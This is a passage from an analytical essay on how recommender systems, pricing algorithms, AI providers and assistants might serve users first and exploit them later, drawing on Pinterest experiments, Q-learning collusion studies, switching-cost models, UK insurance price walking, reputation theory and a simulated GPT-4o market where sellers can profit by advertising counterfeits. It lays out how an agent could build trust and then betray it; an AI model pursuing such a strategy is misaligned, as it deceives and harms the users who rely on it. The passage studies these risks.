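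They then built rewards from these signs. One gives a recommendation credit for saves and downloads later in the same visit, with less credit the later they come. Another penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once, and a third rewards interest in topics new to the user. In three- to four-week tests on 1.5% of traffic, the reward for deeper visits increased visits with some meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

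Pinterest's first penalty for abandoned images applied to any image closed within one second. Average results improved, but longer measurement showed that less engaged users were becoming less active. Pinterest then shortened the limit to half a second for those users and kept it at one second for its core users. Activity then rose in both groups.

None of this is exploitation, since people hid and reported fewer images after the change, and a system rewarded only for retention gains little by driving users away. But the system already has two of the things a learner needs to serve users first and exploit them later: a reward that extends beyond the next click, and separate treatment for more and less committed users. Pinterest noticed the harm because the affected users became less active. Equally dissatisfied users who were more attached might have stayed just as active, and the retention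 measure would then have missed the harm.

Two features limit how far ahead the system can learn. The reward program matches each recommendation with what the user does during the rest of that day, which is far too short a period for learning a shift that takes years. And Pinterest's staff use a separate search to set the trade-off between immediate and later engagement, so the ranking model doesn't learn it. They choose weights that hold immediate engagement steady while improving retention. Those choices could slowly shift the system towards exploitation, one test at a time, without the model representing the shift.

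### What pricing algorithms learn in simulations

Economists have tested Q-learning most thoroughly on prices. In many simulations, competing sellers using Q-learning end up charging more than the competitive price, without communicating or being instructed to collude. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this can happen simply because the sellers stop experimenting too soon. If they all happen to charge the high price while exploring, they never learn that undercutting a rival would be more profitable, so they keep charging it. The proof also shows that they can settle on the competitive price in the same way, so the outcome depends on chance during exploration.

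This matters for the kettle shop because an algorithm can get stuck serving users or exploiting them, and so never find the profitable shift from one to the other. Suppose it starts with zeros in its table and always takes the action that looks best. If it first happens to serve an attached user, the entry for serving becomes positive while the entry for exploiting stays at zero, so it keeps serving attached users forever. If it first happens to exploit a newcomer, it keeps exploiting newcomers and earns about 9 from each instead of the 25.4 available.

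A high enough discount factor protected the user in the worked example, but patience can work against users when sellers learn alongside one another. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) finds that Q-learning sellers with high discount factors charge constant supracompetitive prices whether demand is strong or weak, because patient sellers can sustain collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) reports more collusion where users gain from one another's presence. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), keeping the same sellers matched with each other raised prices in all twenty paired runs. Prices rose as much even when sellers could not see their rival's price and so could not punish a cut.

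It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also reports that collusion disappeared in one set of simulations when the algorithms explored enough, and in another when sellers moved their algorithms from the training environment to the market.

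All these studies concern sellers learning about other sellers. Simulations in which customers are slow to leave are closer to the serve-then-exploit question, and the closest is *Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025). Three sellers set prices over four rounds, and a seller that charges less than the average gains only some of its rivals' customers for the next round, as happens when switching is costly or buyers are loyal. This alone gives sellers a reason to start with low prices and raise them towards the end. Sellers can also go out of business. In one case, a learning seller with a large cost advantage priced close to its cost until a rival dropped out in the third round, and then both remaining sellers raised prices. Customers did not always lose over the four rounds, because the early discounts sometimes outweighed the later increases.

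Without being told to, the algorithms learned to charge low prices first and raise them later. But each seller charged everyone the same price, so none could treat old customers differently from new ones. Trading also ended after a fixed four rounds, which gave the sellers a reason to raise prices that an open-ended business would not have.

Other work covers separate parts of the problem. *Ergodic control of a heterogeneous population and application to electricity pricing* (2022) calculates the best long-run prices for an electricity supplier in a simple model. Without switching costs a constant price is best, but above a certain switching cost the supplier does better with prices that rise and fall in a cycle. The calculation shows what a learner could gain from such a policy, but not whether it would find it. *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized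 Retail Promotions* (2024) built a simulated shop in which learning agents choose coupons for individual customers. When every customer got the same coupon, larger discounts kept more of them, but offering no discount brought in the most revenue over 70 periods. *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (2019) comes closest to real customers, because it used data from the Spanish bank BBVA to train an algorithm that sets insurance renewal prices. One version aimed to maximise revenue alone, and another aimed to maximise it while keeping a minimum share of customers. Since the study deals with renewals, it leaves out how the insurer treats people before they become customers.

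None of these simulations tests the shift directly. A direct test would give a learning algorithm both new and established customers, let it see signs of attachment and set terms for each person, and run long enough for exploited customers to leave. Such an experiment would be easy to build from the two-state example, but none appears to have been published.

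## Switching costs and network effects

The company in the worked example had no rivals. Rivals who expect the same profit from attached users will spend money to win newcomers first, and that spending can give customers some or all of the profit in advance.

### Early bargains and later high prices

Klemperer studied this in 1987 with a two-period model, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) sets out the simplest version. Two identical sellers compete for one buyer, who needs one unit in each period. Suppose each unit costs $5 to supply, and switching sellers between periods costs the buyer $4 in time and trouble. Nobody discounts the future, and neither seller can make a binding promise about its second-period price.

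In the second period, the rival would sell for as little as $5, but switching would cost the buyer $9 in all, so the first seller can charge just under $9 and earn $4. In the first period, both sellers know that the winner will earn that $4 later, so each is willing to lose up to $4 to get the buyer, which drives the first price down to $1. The buyer pays $1 and then $9, for the same $10 total as without switching costs, and the winning seller makes no profit over the two periods. In general, with unit costs c₁ and c₂ and a switching cost s, the prices are c₁ − s and c₂ + s.

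A buyer who was free to leave would refuse the $9 price, but an informed buyer might well accept today's price and the later $9 price as a package. In this simplest case, both sellers would charge the same later price, so a buyer who compares only today's prices chooses as well as one who anticipates the later price.

The later price is also lower when new customers and sellers keep entering the market. In Farrell and Klemperer's example of this case, if the discount factor times the chance that a customer still needs the product next period is 0.9, newcomers pay $1.40 and established customers pay $5.40, which is 40 cents above cost. Established customers pay this markup for as long as they stay, but it remains small because they could always spend $4 to switch to another seller's $1.40 offer.

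### When the early bargain falls short

Foresight starts to matter once the sellers differ. Suppose seller B can supply the second unit for $3, while A's cost is still $5. A buyer attached to A will later pay $7, which is B's cost plus the switching cost, and a buyer attached to B will pay $9. A expects a later profit of $2, so it can't charge less than $3 in the first period without losing money overall. A buyer who plans ahead sees that A's best offer totals $10 over the two periods, so B has to charge $1 in the first period to match it. A naive buyer compares only the first-period prices and accepts B's offer of just under $3. This buyer pays almost $12 in total, nearly $2 more than the buyer who plans ahead, and the difference goes to B.

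Weak early competition has a larger effect. A seller with no rival in the first period could charge $5 and then $9, for a total of $14.

There is also a limit to how low the first price can go. If the switching cost were $8, the formula would give a first price of minus $3, but a seller that paid people $3 to sign up would attract many who took the money and never came back. If the seller charges zero instead, the buyer pays nothing at first and then $13. Many online services already charge users nothing, often because advertisers pay for them. These services may compete for newcomers through better features, but they may also spend the expected profit on marketing. Farrell and Klemperer point out that in that case, switching costs leave customers worse off even if the companies gain nothing.

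The last problem is that exploitation can cost the user more than it earns the seller. Suppose the seller keeps its second price at $5 but cuts quality, which costs the buyer $4 and saves the seller only $1. Competition can then lower the first price by only $1. The buyer pays $9 and loses $4 in quality, so is $3 worse off than without switching costs. The kettle shop's established customer likewise overpays by $20, but part of that goes to the manufacturer of the more expensive kettle. Even if the shop passed all its extra profit on to newcomers, its customers would lose overall.

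### One price for everyone or a price for each customer

A real seller has both attached and unattached customers. If it must charge them all the same price, it can either harvest, by charging attached customers more, or invest, by charging less to win new ones. Suppose a $1 price cut would bring in 20 new customers worth $4 each. A seller with 100 attached customers would give up $100 to gain $80, so it keeps its price high, while a seller with 50 would give up only $50, so it cuts. Farrell and Klemperer call the larger seller a "fat cat", which tends to lose market share to smaller rivals that charge less.

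Personal terms remove this conflict, because both sellers can offer the discount to the 20 newcomers alone and keep charging their established customers full price. As *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* notes, companies that set prices by loyalty can compete fiercely for other companies' customers without reducing the profit from their own. A common price protects people who never compare prices, because the seller must keep it low enough for those who do. Customers lose that protection when an assistant makes a separate recommendation to each of them.

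Companies don't necessarily gain from tailoring terms to each customer. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Chen in which two sellers earn less when they can charge old and new customers different prices, because each lures away the other's customers. They still earn more than they would without switching costs. In a later model by Taylor, with three or more sellers, competition for new customers uses up the profit that sellers will make from them once they are established.

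Economists disagree about whether switching costs raise prices on average. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that they usually do. Dube, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, found that prices may instead fall. In their model, which they fitted to purchases of everyday packaged goods, products differ and customers are only partly locked in. The switching cost is people's psychological tendency to buy the brand they bought last time.

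A small switching cost lets a customer's current seller charge slightly more and makes the rival charge slightly less to attract that customer. These two changes roughly cancel out, but each customer also becomes more valuable to win, which pushes both prices down. *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices* (Cabral, 2008) argues that this result is fairly general when switching costs are low. Cabral's later *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* finds that switching costs intensify competition between two nearly equal sellers, or between very patient ones, and weaken it in markets that were not very competitive to begin with. Fabra and Garcia's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* also finds that switching costs lower prices in the long run, but that prices fall more slowly while one company dominates. *Re-examining the effects of switching costs* finds that they lower long-run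 prices unless consumers are much more patient than companies.

Evidence from the American telephone market suggests the opposite. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard found that AT&T and MCI, which charged old and new customers the same price, cut their prices after businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free 800 numbers when changing phone company. The cuts were biggest on large contracts. The two findings are compatible, since giving up a phone number would be much harder for a business than trying another margarine would be for a shopper. Also, when new customers pay less than existing ones, a low average price is weak evidence that existing customers pay low prices.

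### Leaving a network

A network effect is the value each user gets from other people using the same service. Suppose each user of a messaging service has 20 friends on it and values contact with each friend at $1 a month. A new service is just as good, and the old one starts to take $10 a month from each user through fees or intrusive advertising. The whole group would gain by moving together, but anyone who moved alone would give up $20 of contact to avoid a $10 loss. The old service could take almost $20 a month from each user before anyone had a reason to leave without the others.

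If six of the friends do leave, the new service is worth $6 to the next user. The old one is worth only $4, which is $14 for the remaining friends minus the $10, so that user leaves too, and the rest have even more reason to follow. A network can therefore keep nearly all its users through a long decline and then lose them quickly. A learning algorithm that exploited only a few users as a trial would lose almost none of them, because their friends would still be there. Users can leave much more easily if they can use both services at once.

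Farrell and Klemperer call the burden that early users' choices place on later ones "collective switching costs". They point out that early competition rewards the users whose choices decide which network wins. With an individual switching cost, the buyer who pays $9 has at least had the $1 offer, but on a network, early members may get the bargain while people who join after it has won pay the higher price.

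### Home and motor insurance in the UK

Insurance offers unusually good field evidence because the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), could see what companies charged new and established customers, and later banned the difference. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020) gives average prices for customers with a typical risk.

| Type of insurance | New customer | Customer for more than 5 years | Difference |
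|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | 146% |

Some insurers raised a customer's price at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. Most insurers took account of how likely the customer was to switch, and some made automatic renewal hard to stop. Many customers didn't know about price walking, and those who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. The FCA found that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk.

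Price walking meets the definition of exploitation fairly well, at least for customers who didn't know about it. It happened despite strong competition for new customers, who bought many of their policies through price comparison websites. Some of the profit from renewals paid for new customers' low prices, and some probably went into marketing, since insurers spent about £2 billion a year on attracting business. But insurers chose to use predictions of who would stay, and the FCA did not find that algorithms had discovered price walking on their own.

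Since 1 January 2022, insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would pay through the same sales channel. An insurer can still exploit its established customers, but only by raising its price to new customers as well. The rule therefore restores the conflict between exploiting existing customers and attracting new ones, which personal prices had removed.

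Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined the effect for the FCA in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, using records from 16 home and 13 motor insurers covering 2019 to early 2024.

| Average price | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
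| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

After the ban, the extra amount that existing home insurance customers paid compared with new ones fell from £95.38 to £49.17. In motor insurance, new customers had paid £20.76 more than existing ones, and after the ban they paid £109.19 more. Chan and colleagues count this as an improvement too, because established motor customers are much less risky to insure and had been paying almost as much as new ones. Profit margins still rose the longer customers stayed, but less steeply. The FCA attributes most of the remaining rise to legitimate causes. For example, people who care less about price choose more expensive policies from the start and are also more likely to renew.

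These averages don't isolate the effect of the ban, because the pandemic had reduced driving before it and inflation raised repair costs after it. The ban covered every insurer, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so Chan and colleagues compared policies that had heavy price walking before the ban with those that had little. They estimate that the reforms lowered motor prices by £6.63 per policy, worth about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. In home insurance they found no statistically significant effect.

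So there is good evidence that the gap between loyal and new customers narrowed, and weaker evidence that customers as a whole paid less. Insurers could also have made up for lost profit by cutting quality, but the evidence for this is mixed. Cover limits rose, but so did the compulsory excess in motor insurance, the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves.

### AI providers that are open early and closed late

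*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that sell access to an AI model. In its economic model, a provider supplies app developers and also runs an app that competes with theirs. In the first period, developers spend money building their products around the provider's AI model. In the second, they can move to another provider only at a cost.

Proposition 3 of the paper describes a provider that is "open early, closed late". If moving would cost developers more than the profit per period the provider would lose by treating them equally, the provider does best to first give them the same quality of service as its own app, so that they sign up. It then lowers their quality until they are indifferent between staying and leaving. If a developer could earn 10 with another provider and moving costs 4, the provider can worsen the service until the developer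 earns only 6. It can do this without changing its price, by slowing its responses, limiting how much text the model will accept, or withholding features. Some developers who would have built good products may foresee this and never start.

Besanson assumes a single provider. With no rival bidding for developers in the first period, the provider doesn't have to give up its later profit by offering them better terms at the start. In practice, several large providers compete, and developers can use software that routes requests to the model they prefer. Besanson accepts that such software weakens the incentive to exploit, and treats the paper's figures for switching costs as judgements rather than measurements.

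No confirmed case exists yet. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage or a change in developers' requests could look the same from outside, and that only repeated, matched tests comparing the service a provider gives its own app with the service it gives outside customers could tell these explanations apart.

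### How hard it is to leave an AI assistant

An assistant works just as well if none of its user's friends have it, so people can mostly switch without their friends switching too. Many people also already have a second assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two in the past six months, and it calls switching costs negligible. But the survey recruited mainly through technology forums, where people are unusually willing to try new tools.

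*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, weighted to represent all such users nationally. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Zou, who works at the company Profound, could not determine how much people stay with an assistant out of habit and how much because it suits the task. Those who mainly used Google's Gemini were the least likely to divide their tasks but reported the lowest switching costs, so some people evidently stay with one assistant without finding it hard to leave.

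People who use several assistants can still find some tasks hard to move. Participants interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) moved work freely between models, for example drafting an essay with one and polishing it with another. But one participant kept his hobbies on Gemini, which already knew that he was "crazy about birds", because teaching another model about himself would take too much effort. A company that looked only at such a user's total activity might conclude that he was free to leave, while a system that tracked tasks separately could find the one he was reluctant to move.

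This kind of attachment can grow without the user deciding anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 user messages that led ChatGPT to update its stored memory, and found that the system had far more influence than the user over what it saved. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that such memories make leaving harder, and that data portability rules would weaken this effect. That argument is theoretical, and neither paper measures how many people stay because of memory.

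Moving the text itself is cheap. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the charge for continuing a long conversation with one provider to the charge for sending the same history to another. Providers heavily discount text they have recently processed and kept in a temporary cache. For a history of 200,000 tokens (word fragments), the new provider's first charge was about 26 times the old provider's discounted charge, but 44% lower than the old provider's undiscounted charge. Later messages to the new provider could use its own cache. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) predicts that shared technical standards will make switching easier, while caches and long-term memory will make it harder.

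AI could also do the work of moving. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), agents will be able to convert data and test new connections from start to finish, which would remove any lock-in that came only from the labour of migration. Users would still be locked in if other people refused to move, or if they couldn't export their history, such as the interaction data a company has used to train a better model for them. A downloaded list of past orders would not give a rival shop everything the kettle assistant had learned from them.

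For some users, even a complete history is not enough. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studied people in China who tried to rebuild AI companions that were disrupted during a change in regulation. They judged the result by its vocabulary, emotional tone and attentiveness as well as its shared memories. Some felt that their companion had come back, but others who had recovered the conversations still described the result as "a copy" or "a stranger".

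## When it pays to betray a good reputation

An attached user may stay with a service after noticing that it has got worse, but newcomers and users who can leave easily choose based on what they expect from it. An agent's reputation is how these users expect it to behave, given its record. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled when an agent should protect its reputation and when it gains more by using it up.

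### How a record changes a belief

In most of these models, an agent is either a "commitment type", which always serves users whatever it could gain by doing otherwise, or an opportunist, which serves them only when it benefits from doing so. Users can't see which type they face, so they start with a guess and revise it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

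Suppose new customers give the kettle shop a 10% chance of being committed to honest advice, and expect an opportunistic shop to be honest 70% of the time. After one honest recommendation, the probability that the shop is committed becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.14.

After ten honest recommendations in a row, the probability that the shop is committed is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰), or about 0.80. If customers recognise a single dishonest recommendation, the probability falls to zero, because a committed shop would never have made it.

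How much a good record proves depends on what an opportunist would have done in the same position. If customers expected even an opportunist to be honest in the first ten sales, ten honest recommendations would leave the probability at 10%. Customers might still be happy to buy, since either type would serve them well for now. In the models below, people apply Bayes' rule correctly, though real users may follow much simpler learning rules.

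### Honest in small matters

In Sobel's models, one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives they can infer only from actions. An adviser may be a friend, who wants what is best for the person asking, or an enemy, who gains from misleading them. People would soon stop listening to an enemy who always lied, so the enemy gives true and useful advice until a lie is worth more than the credibility it destroys.

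When a shop betrays its good reputation depends on the stakes. Suppose dishonest advice about a kettle would earn the shop an extra $20, but the customer would never trust it again. Next month the same customer will ask about a new kitchen, and lying then would earn an extra $300. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the later lie is worth $297 today, so the shop gives honest advice about the kettle. If the customer asked about the kitchen first, the shop would lie immediately.

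People often protect themselves by trusting a stranger with small things first, and with larger ones only if that goes well. This exposes agents that will cheat for a small gain, but not those waiting for a large one. For example, a user who lets an assistant choose kettles for a year before asking it about mortgages has seen only how it behaves when little is at stake.

In Sobel's theory, reliable conduct also brings future business, so long-term arrangements can work without a binding contract, at least while enough business lies ahead.

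### When everyone knows the end date

The economist Selten had shown how a known end date could stop a reputation from forming. In his example, a chain store faces one possible rival in each of a series of towns. Say the store earns 2 in a town where the rival stays out, 0 if it lets the rival in peacefully, and −1 if it starts a price war. The rival gains ½ from peaceful entry and loses ½ in a price war. In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it won't fight, and the rival enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore can't deter the last rival, so the store won't fight there either. As with the service that had a known closing date, the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so every rival enters, however many towns there are.

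In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) changed one assumption, so that rivals see a small chance that the store benefits from fighting. An ordinary store can then gain by acting as if it did. With these payoffs, a rival stays out if it believes the probability that the store benefits from fighting is above (½)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including the rival's own.

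If the initial belief is 10%, rivals stay out until three towns remain, because 0.1 is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8. The third-to-last rival enters, and an ordinary store fights it with probability ⅓. The total probability of a price war is then 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4, and if one breaks out, the belief rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Even an initial belief of 0.1% keeps rivals out until about the last ten towns, whether the store operates in 20 towns or 2,000.

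The result applies to good conduct as well as toughness. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. If each player has a small chance of being committed to copying the other's last move, both cooperate until the last few rounds.

The same arithmetic applies to the kettle shop. Suppose customers arrive one at a time, see the whole record, and buy only if they expect at least an even chance of honest advice. They again start by giving a 10% chance that the shop is committed to honesty. An opportunistic shop advises every customer honestly until four remain. It exploits the first of these four with a probability of 22%. If customers continue to trust it, the probability rises to 57% for the second, 67% for the third, and 100% for the last.

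In the earlier worked example, a very patient agent started exploiting users 45 periods before the end because most exploited users stayed. Here betrayal is public, and the shop loses all its later business after a single betrayal, so it waits much longer before exploiting anyone.

An impatient agent doesn't build this kind of reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary store that earns 2 from each rival it deters gives in to the first rival that enters if its discount factor is below one third. In their basic model, the store behaves the same way towards one rival with many chances to enter as towards many rivals with one chance each, which suggests that the logic could also apply to an assistant with a single long-term user.

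A reputation can survive even when nobody believes it, as Milgrom and Roberts showed in a companion paper in the same journal issue. Every rival may know that the store is ordinary and still stay out if it is unsure whether the others know, because it expects the store to fight in order to impress them. By the same logic, an opportunistic shop might keep serving customers who have all privately realized that it is opportunistic, as long as this has not become public knowledge.

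Laboratory subjects behave roughly as these models predict. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) cites experiments in which trust and repayment grew over repeated rounds, then often fell suddenly as a known end approached.

### What patience guarantees

Most companies have no fixed closing date. In that setting, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a sufficiently patient agent can earn almost as much as it could by making a binding promise about its conduct. There only needs to be some chance, however small, that the agent is the type that would keep such a promise. A reputation can therefore partly replace the commitment that the kettle shop could not make to newcomers.

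Wolitzky sets out the proof, which counts how many times honest advice can surprise customers. Suppose customers follow the shop's advice on expensive purchases only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be honest. Otherwise they ask only about cheap items. Either way, they see how good the advice was. They start with a 1% belief that the shop is committed to honesty. Each time they think honest advice is less than 50% likely and then receive it, Bayes' rule at least doubles this belief. It can double only six times, from 1% to 64%, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100%. A shop that always gave honest advice would therefore face doubtful customers in at most six periods, however long it stayed in business.

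Suppose the shop earns 1 in each period when customers trust it and 0 when they don't. In the worst case, all six doubtful periods come first, and the shop earns γ⁶ of what it would if customers always trusted it, where γ is the discount factor. That is 94% when γ is 0.99, 53% when it is 0.9, and under 2% when it is 0.5. An opportunist could always copy this policy, so it earns at least this much in any equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour.

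The guarantee depends on customers seeing how the shop behaves even while they doubt it. If doubtful customers refuse to deal with the shop, they never see how it would have treated them, and it may never earn their trust. Pei (2020) notes in *Trust and Betrayals* that when the buyer moves first in this way, a patient seller may earn nothing, even if buyers think it might be committed to honesty. A free trial avoids this problem by letting customers observe the seller's conduct at little risk to themselves.

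Levine and Fudenberg's customers also care only about their current purchase. A user who thinks years ahead is harder to convince. Wolitzky explains that such a user may suspect the agent of planning to behave well only until the user relies on it. Good conduct cannot disprove this, because an agent with that plan would have behaved just as well. The suspicion weakens if the user observes the agent's conduct with enough noise to blur the distinction between situations that normally arise and those that don't. The user then learns the agent's whole strategy, including how it responds to reliance.

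The theorem guarantees the agent's profit but implies little about how it treats people. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, work out how often a patient agent must behave well. Suppose a trusted shop earns 2 per period by serving customers and 3 by exploiting them, while a distrusted shop earns 0 by serving and 1 by exploiting. Customers trust the shop if the chance that it serves them is at least one half. A shop that always served would earn 2 per period. Li and Pei's theorem implies that in some other equilibria, the shop serves only about a third of the time. Customers trust it in two-thirds of periods, and it serves them in half of those, for an average profit of 2.5. In the remaining third, they distrust it and it exploits them for 1, so its overall average is still 2.

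Customers with better alternatives get better treatment in these worst cases, because they demand more before they trust. If they needed a 75% chance of honest advice instead of 50%, and payoffs to the shop stayed the same, the shop would have to serve them at least 60% of the time. Li and Pei draw a similar policy lesson, that subsidising the cheap product, which customers buy when they are doubtful, raises the least effort a firm can get away with on the expensive one.

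### When every seller is tempted

The commitment type is a convenient assumption, but companies that would refuse every profitable betrayal may be rare. Pei's model leaves out the commitment type, so every seller gains from betraying a buyer's trust, and sellers differ only in how much good service costs them. A trusted seller earns 1 by giving bad service and 1 − θ by giving good service, where θ is the cost of good service, which only the seller knows. A seller that nobody trusts earns nothing.

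Suppose buyers will buy only if the chance of good service is at least 50%, and that good service costs some sellers 0.2 and others 0.6. If buyers knew a seller's cost was 0.6, it could earn at most 0.4 per period in the long run. Under Pei's formula, a very patient seller with the same cost can earn up to 0.62 per period if buyers think its cost might be 0.2. The low-cost seller can't earn more than the 0.8 it would get if buyers knew its cost, so only the high-cost seller profits from buyers' uncertainty.

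To collect this extra profit, the high-cost seller has to give bad service some of the time while buyers still trust it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, it always gives bad service once buyers are nearly convinced that it is the low-cost type. At lower levels of reputation it mixes good and bad service, giving good service less often than the low-cost seller does. Buyers expect some bad service even from the best sellers, so a lapse damages the seller's reputation without destroying it, and the seller can rebuild it. Buyers learn a little each time, until no seller can profit from their uncertainty. This takes longer the more patient the seller is.

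Even the "best" seller in this market, which is just the one that loses the least by being honest, betrays buyers. However, the theory describes only the equilibria that are best for the seller, and there are others in which buyers never trust anyone.

### Noisy, short and one-sided records

So far we have assumed that customers can recognise bad treatment, but a disappointing kettle may be the result of bad advice or bad luck. Suppose an honest recommendation turns out badly 10% of the time and an exploitative one 50% of the time, and customers believe that an opportunistic shop would currently be exploiting them. If they are 99% sure that the shop is committed to honesty, one bad kettle lowers that belief only to 95%. If they are 50% sure, the same kettle lowers it to 17%. A shop with an excellent reputation therefore loses little from an occasional betrayal, because customers attribute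 the bad result to luck.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a reputation can't last forever under such conditions if keeping it means resisting a profitable temptation. Wolitzky explains that customers who have seen a very long good record will keep expecting good service whatever happens today, so the agent does better by cheating occasionally. It may cheat rarely, but it never stops for good, and over time customers learn from its record that it is an opportunist. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, Cripps and colleagues extend the argument to long-lasting relationships in which the agent can't see what the other side believes about it.

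This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's theorem because the two results concern different stretches of time. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after period 500 makes up less than 1% of the agent's total discounted payoff. The agent can collect nearly all the value of a good reputation and still eventually lose that reputation, so its earlier patience does not protect users who arrive in period 600.

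Reputations last longer if customers keep some doubt about who they are dealing with. Wolitzky describes a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which the agent's type occasionally changes, as when a company gets a new owner. Customers never become completely sure of the agent's type, so the agent always has a reason to maintain its reputation. Even a small chance of change restores most of this incentive.

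A short record has a different effect. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) modelled customers who see only an agent's most recent conduct and choose how far to trust it. The more they trust it, the more it gains by exploiting them. According to Wolitzky, trust grows gradually with the time since the last betrayal. Once the visible record is completely clean, an opportunistic agent always exploits its customers, and the cycle starts again. Customers still trust a clean record because some agents are honest. If a review site showed only the last 12 months, an opportunist would have at most 12 clean months between betrayals.

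Whether a firm maintains a good reputation also depends on the type of news that reaches customers. In a 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, a firm invests in quality that customers cannot see directly, and news about it arrives at random. If the only news is good, such as a breakthrough that only a high-quality firm could achieve, a firm with a high reputation gains little from another success and lets its quality decline, while a firm with a low reputation invests to get noticed. If the only news is bad, such as a scandal or a breakdown, a firm with a high reputation has the most to lose and keeps investing, while a firm with a low reputation stops.

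The kettle shop's customers may never get either type of news. They can tell that a kettle boils water, but not that a $25 one would have suited them just as well. A shop has no reputational reason to improve bad advice that nobody discovers.

### How eBay sellers behave before they leave

eBay publishes sellers' ratings, so researchers can test some of these ideas on real traders. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, assembled the feedback histories of individual sellers. When a seller received a first negative rating, sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

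Sales might drop after a negative rating because the seller had become careless and buyers noticed, rather than because of the rating itself. The researchers therefore also looked at negative ratings that buyers had evidently entered by mistake, since the comments beside them were full of praise. Sales growth fell sharply after those as well. The sample included only 41 first negative ratings, but the result suggests that the record itself affects trade. Part of the fall may still have come from sellers listing fewer goods because they expected fewer bidders.

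In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain why later complaints arrive faster with a model in which a seller makes less effort after the first negative rating because its damaged reputation is less worth protecting. The model also predicts that sellers with bad records will leave and perhaps return under a new name, and that good sellers will "buy" a reputation by collecting praise as buyers before they start to sell. The data broadly agree with both predictions.

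Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Kreps and Wilson's model would predict this for sellers who plan to quit and exploit their reputations first. But a seller might also have a run of bad luck, lose customers, and quit because of it. The ratings would look much the same in either case, so the finding supports the theory without showing how many sellers betrayed their buyers on purpose.

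Better records seem to improve conduct. When eBay made reports on sellers more accurate, outcomes for buyers improved, but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), who studied the change, conclude that the improvement came mainly from existing sellers behaving better, not from bad ones being driven out.

### A simulated market of GPT-4o sellers

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models are both the buyers and the sellers. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, with five runs per condition. Buyers saw the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. The researchers instructed sellers to maximise their total profit and allowed them to advertise any quality.

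| Goods sold | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high (counterfeit) | $6 | −$4 |
| High quality, advertised as low | −$1 | $9 |

Each seller had $18 a round to spend on production. That would pay for nine counterfeits, with a profit of $54, or four genuine high-quality items, with a profit of $16.

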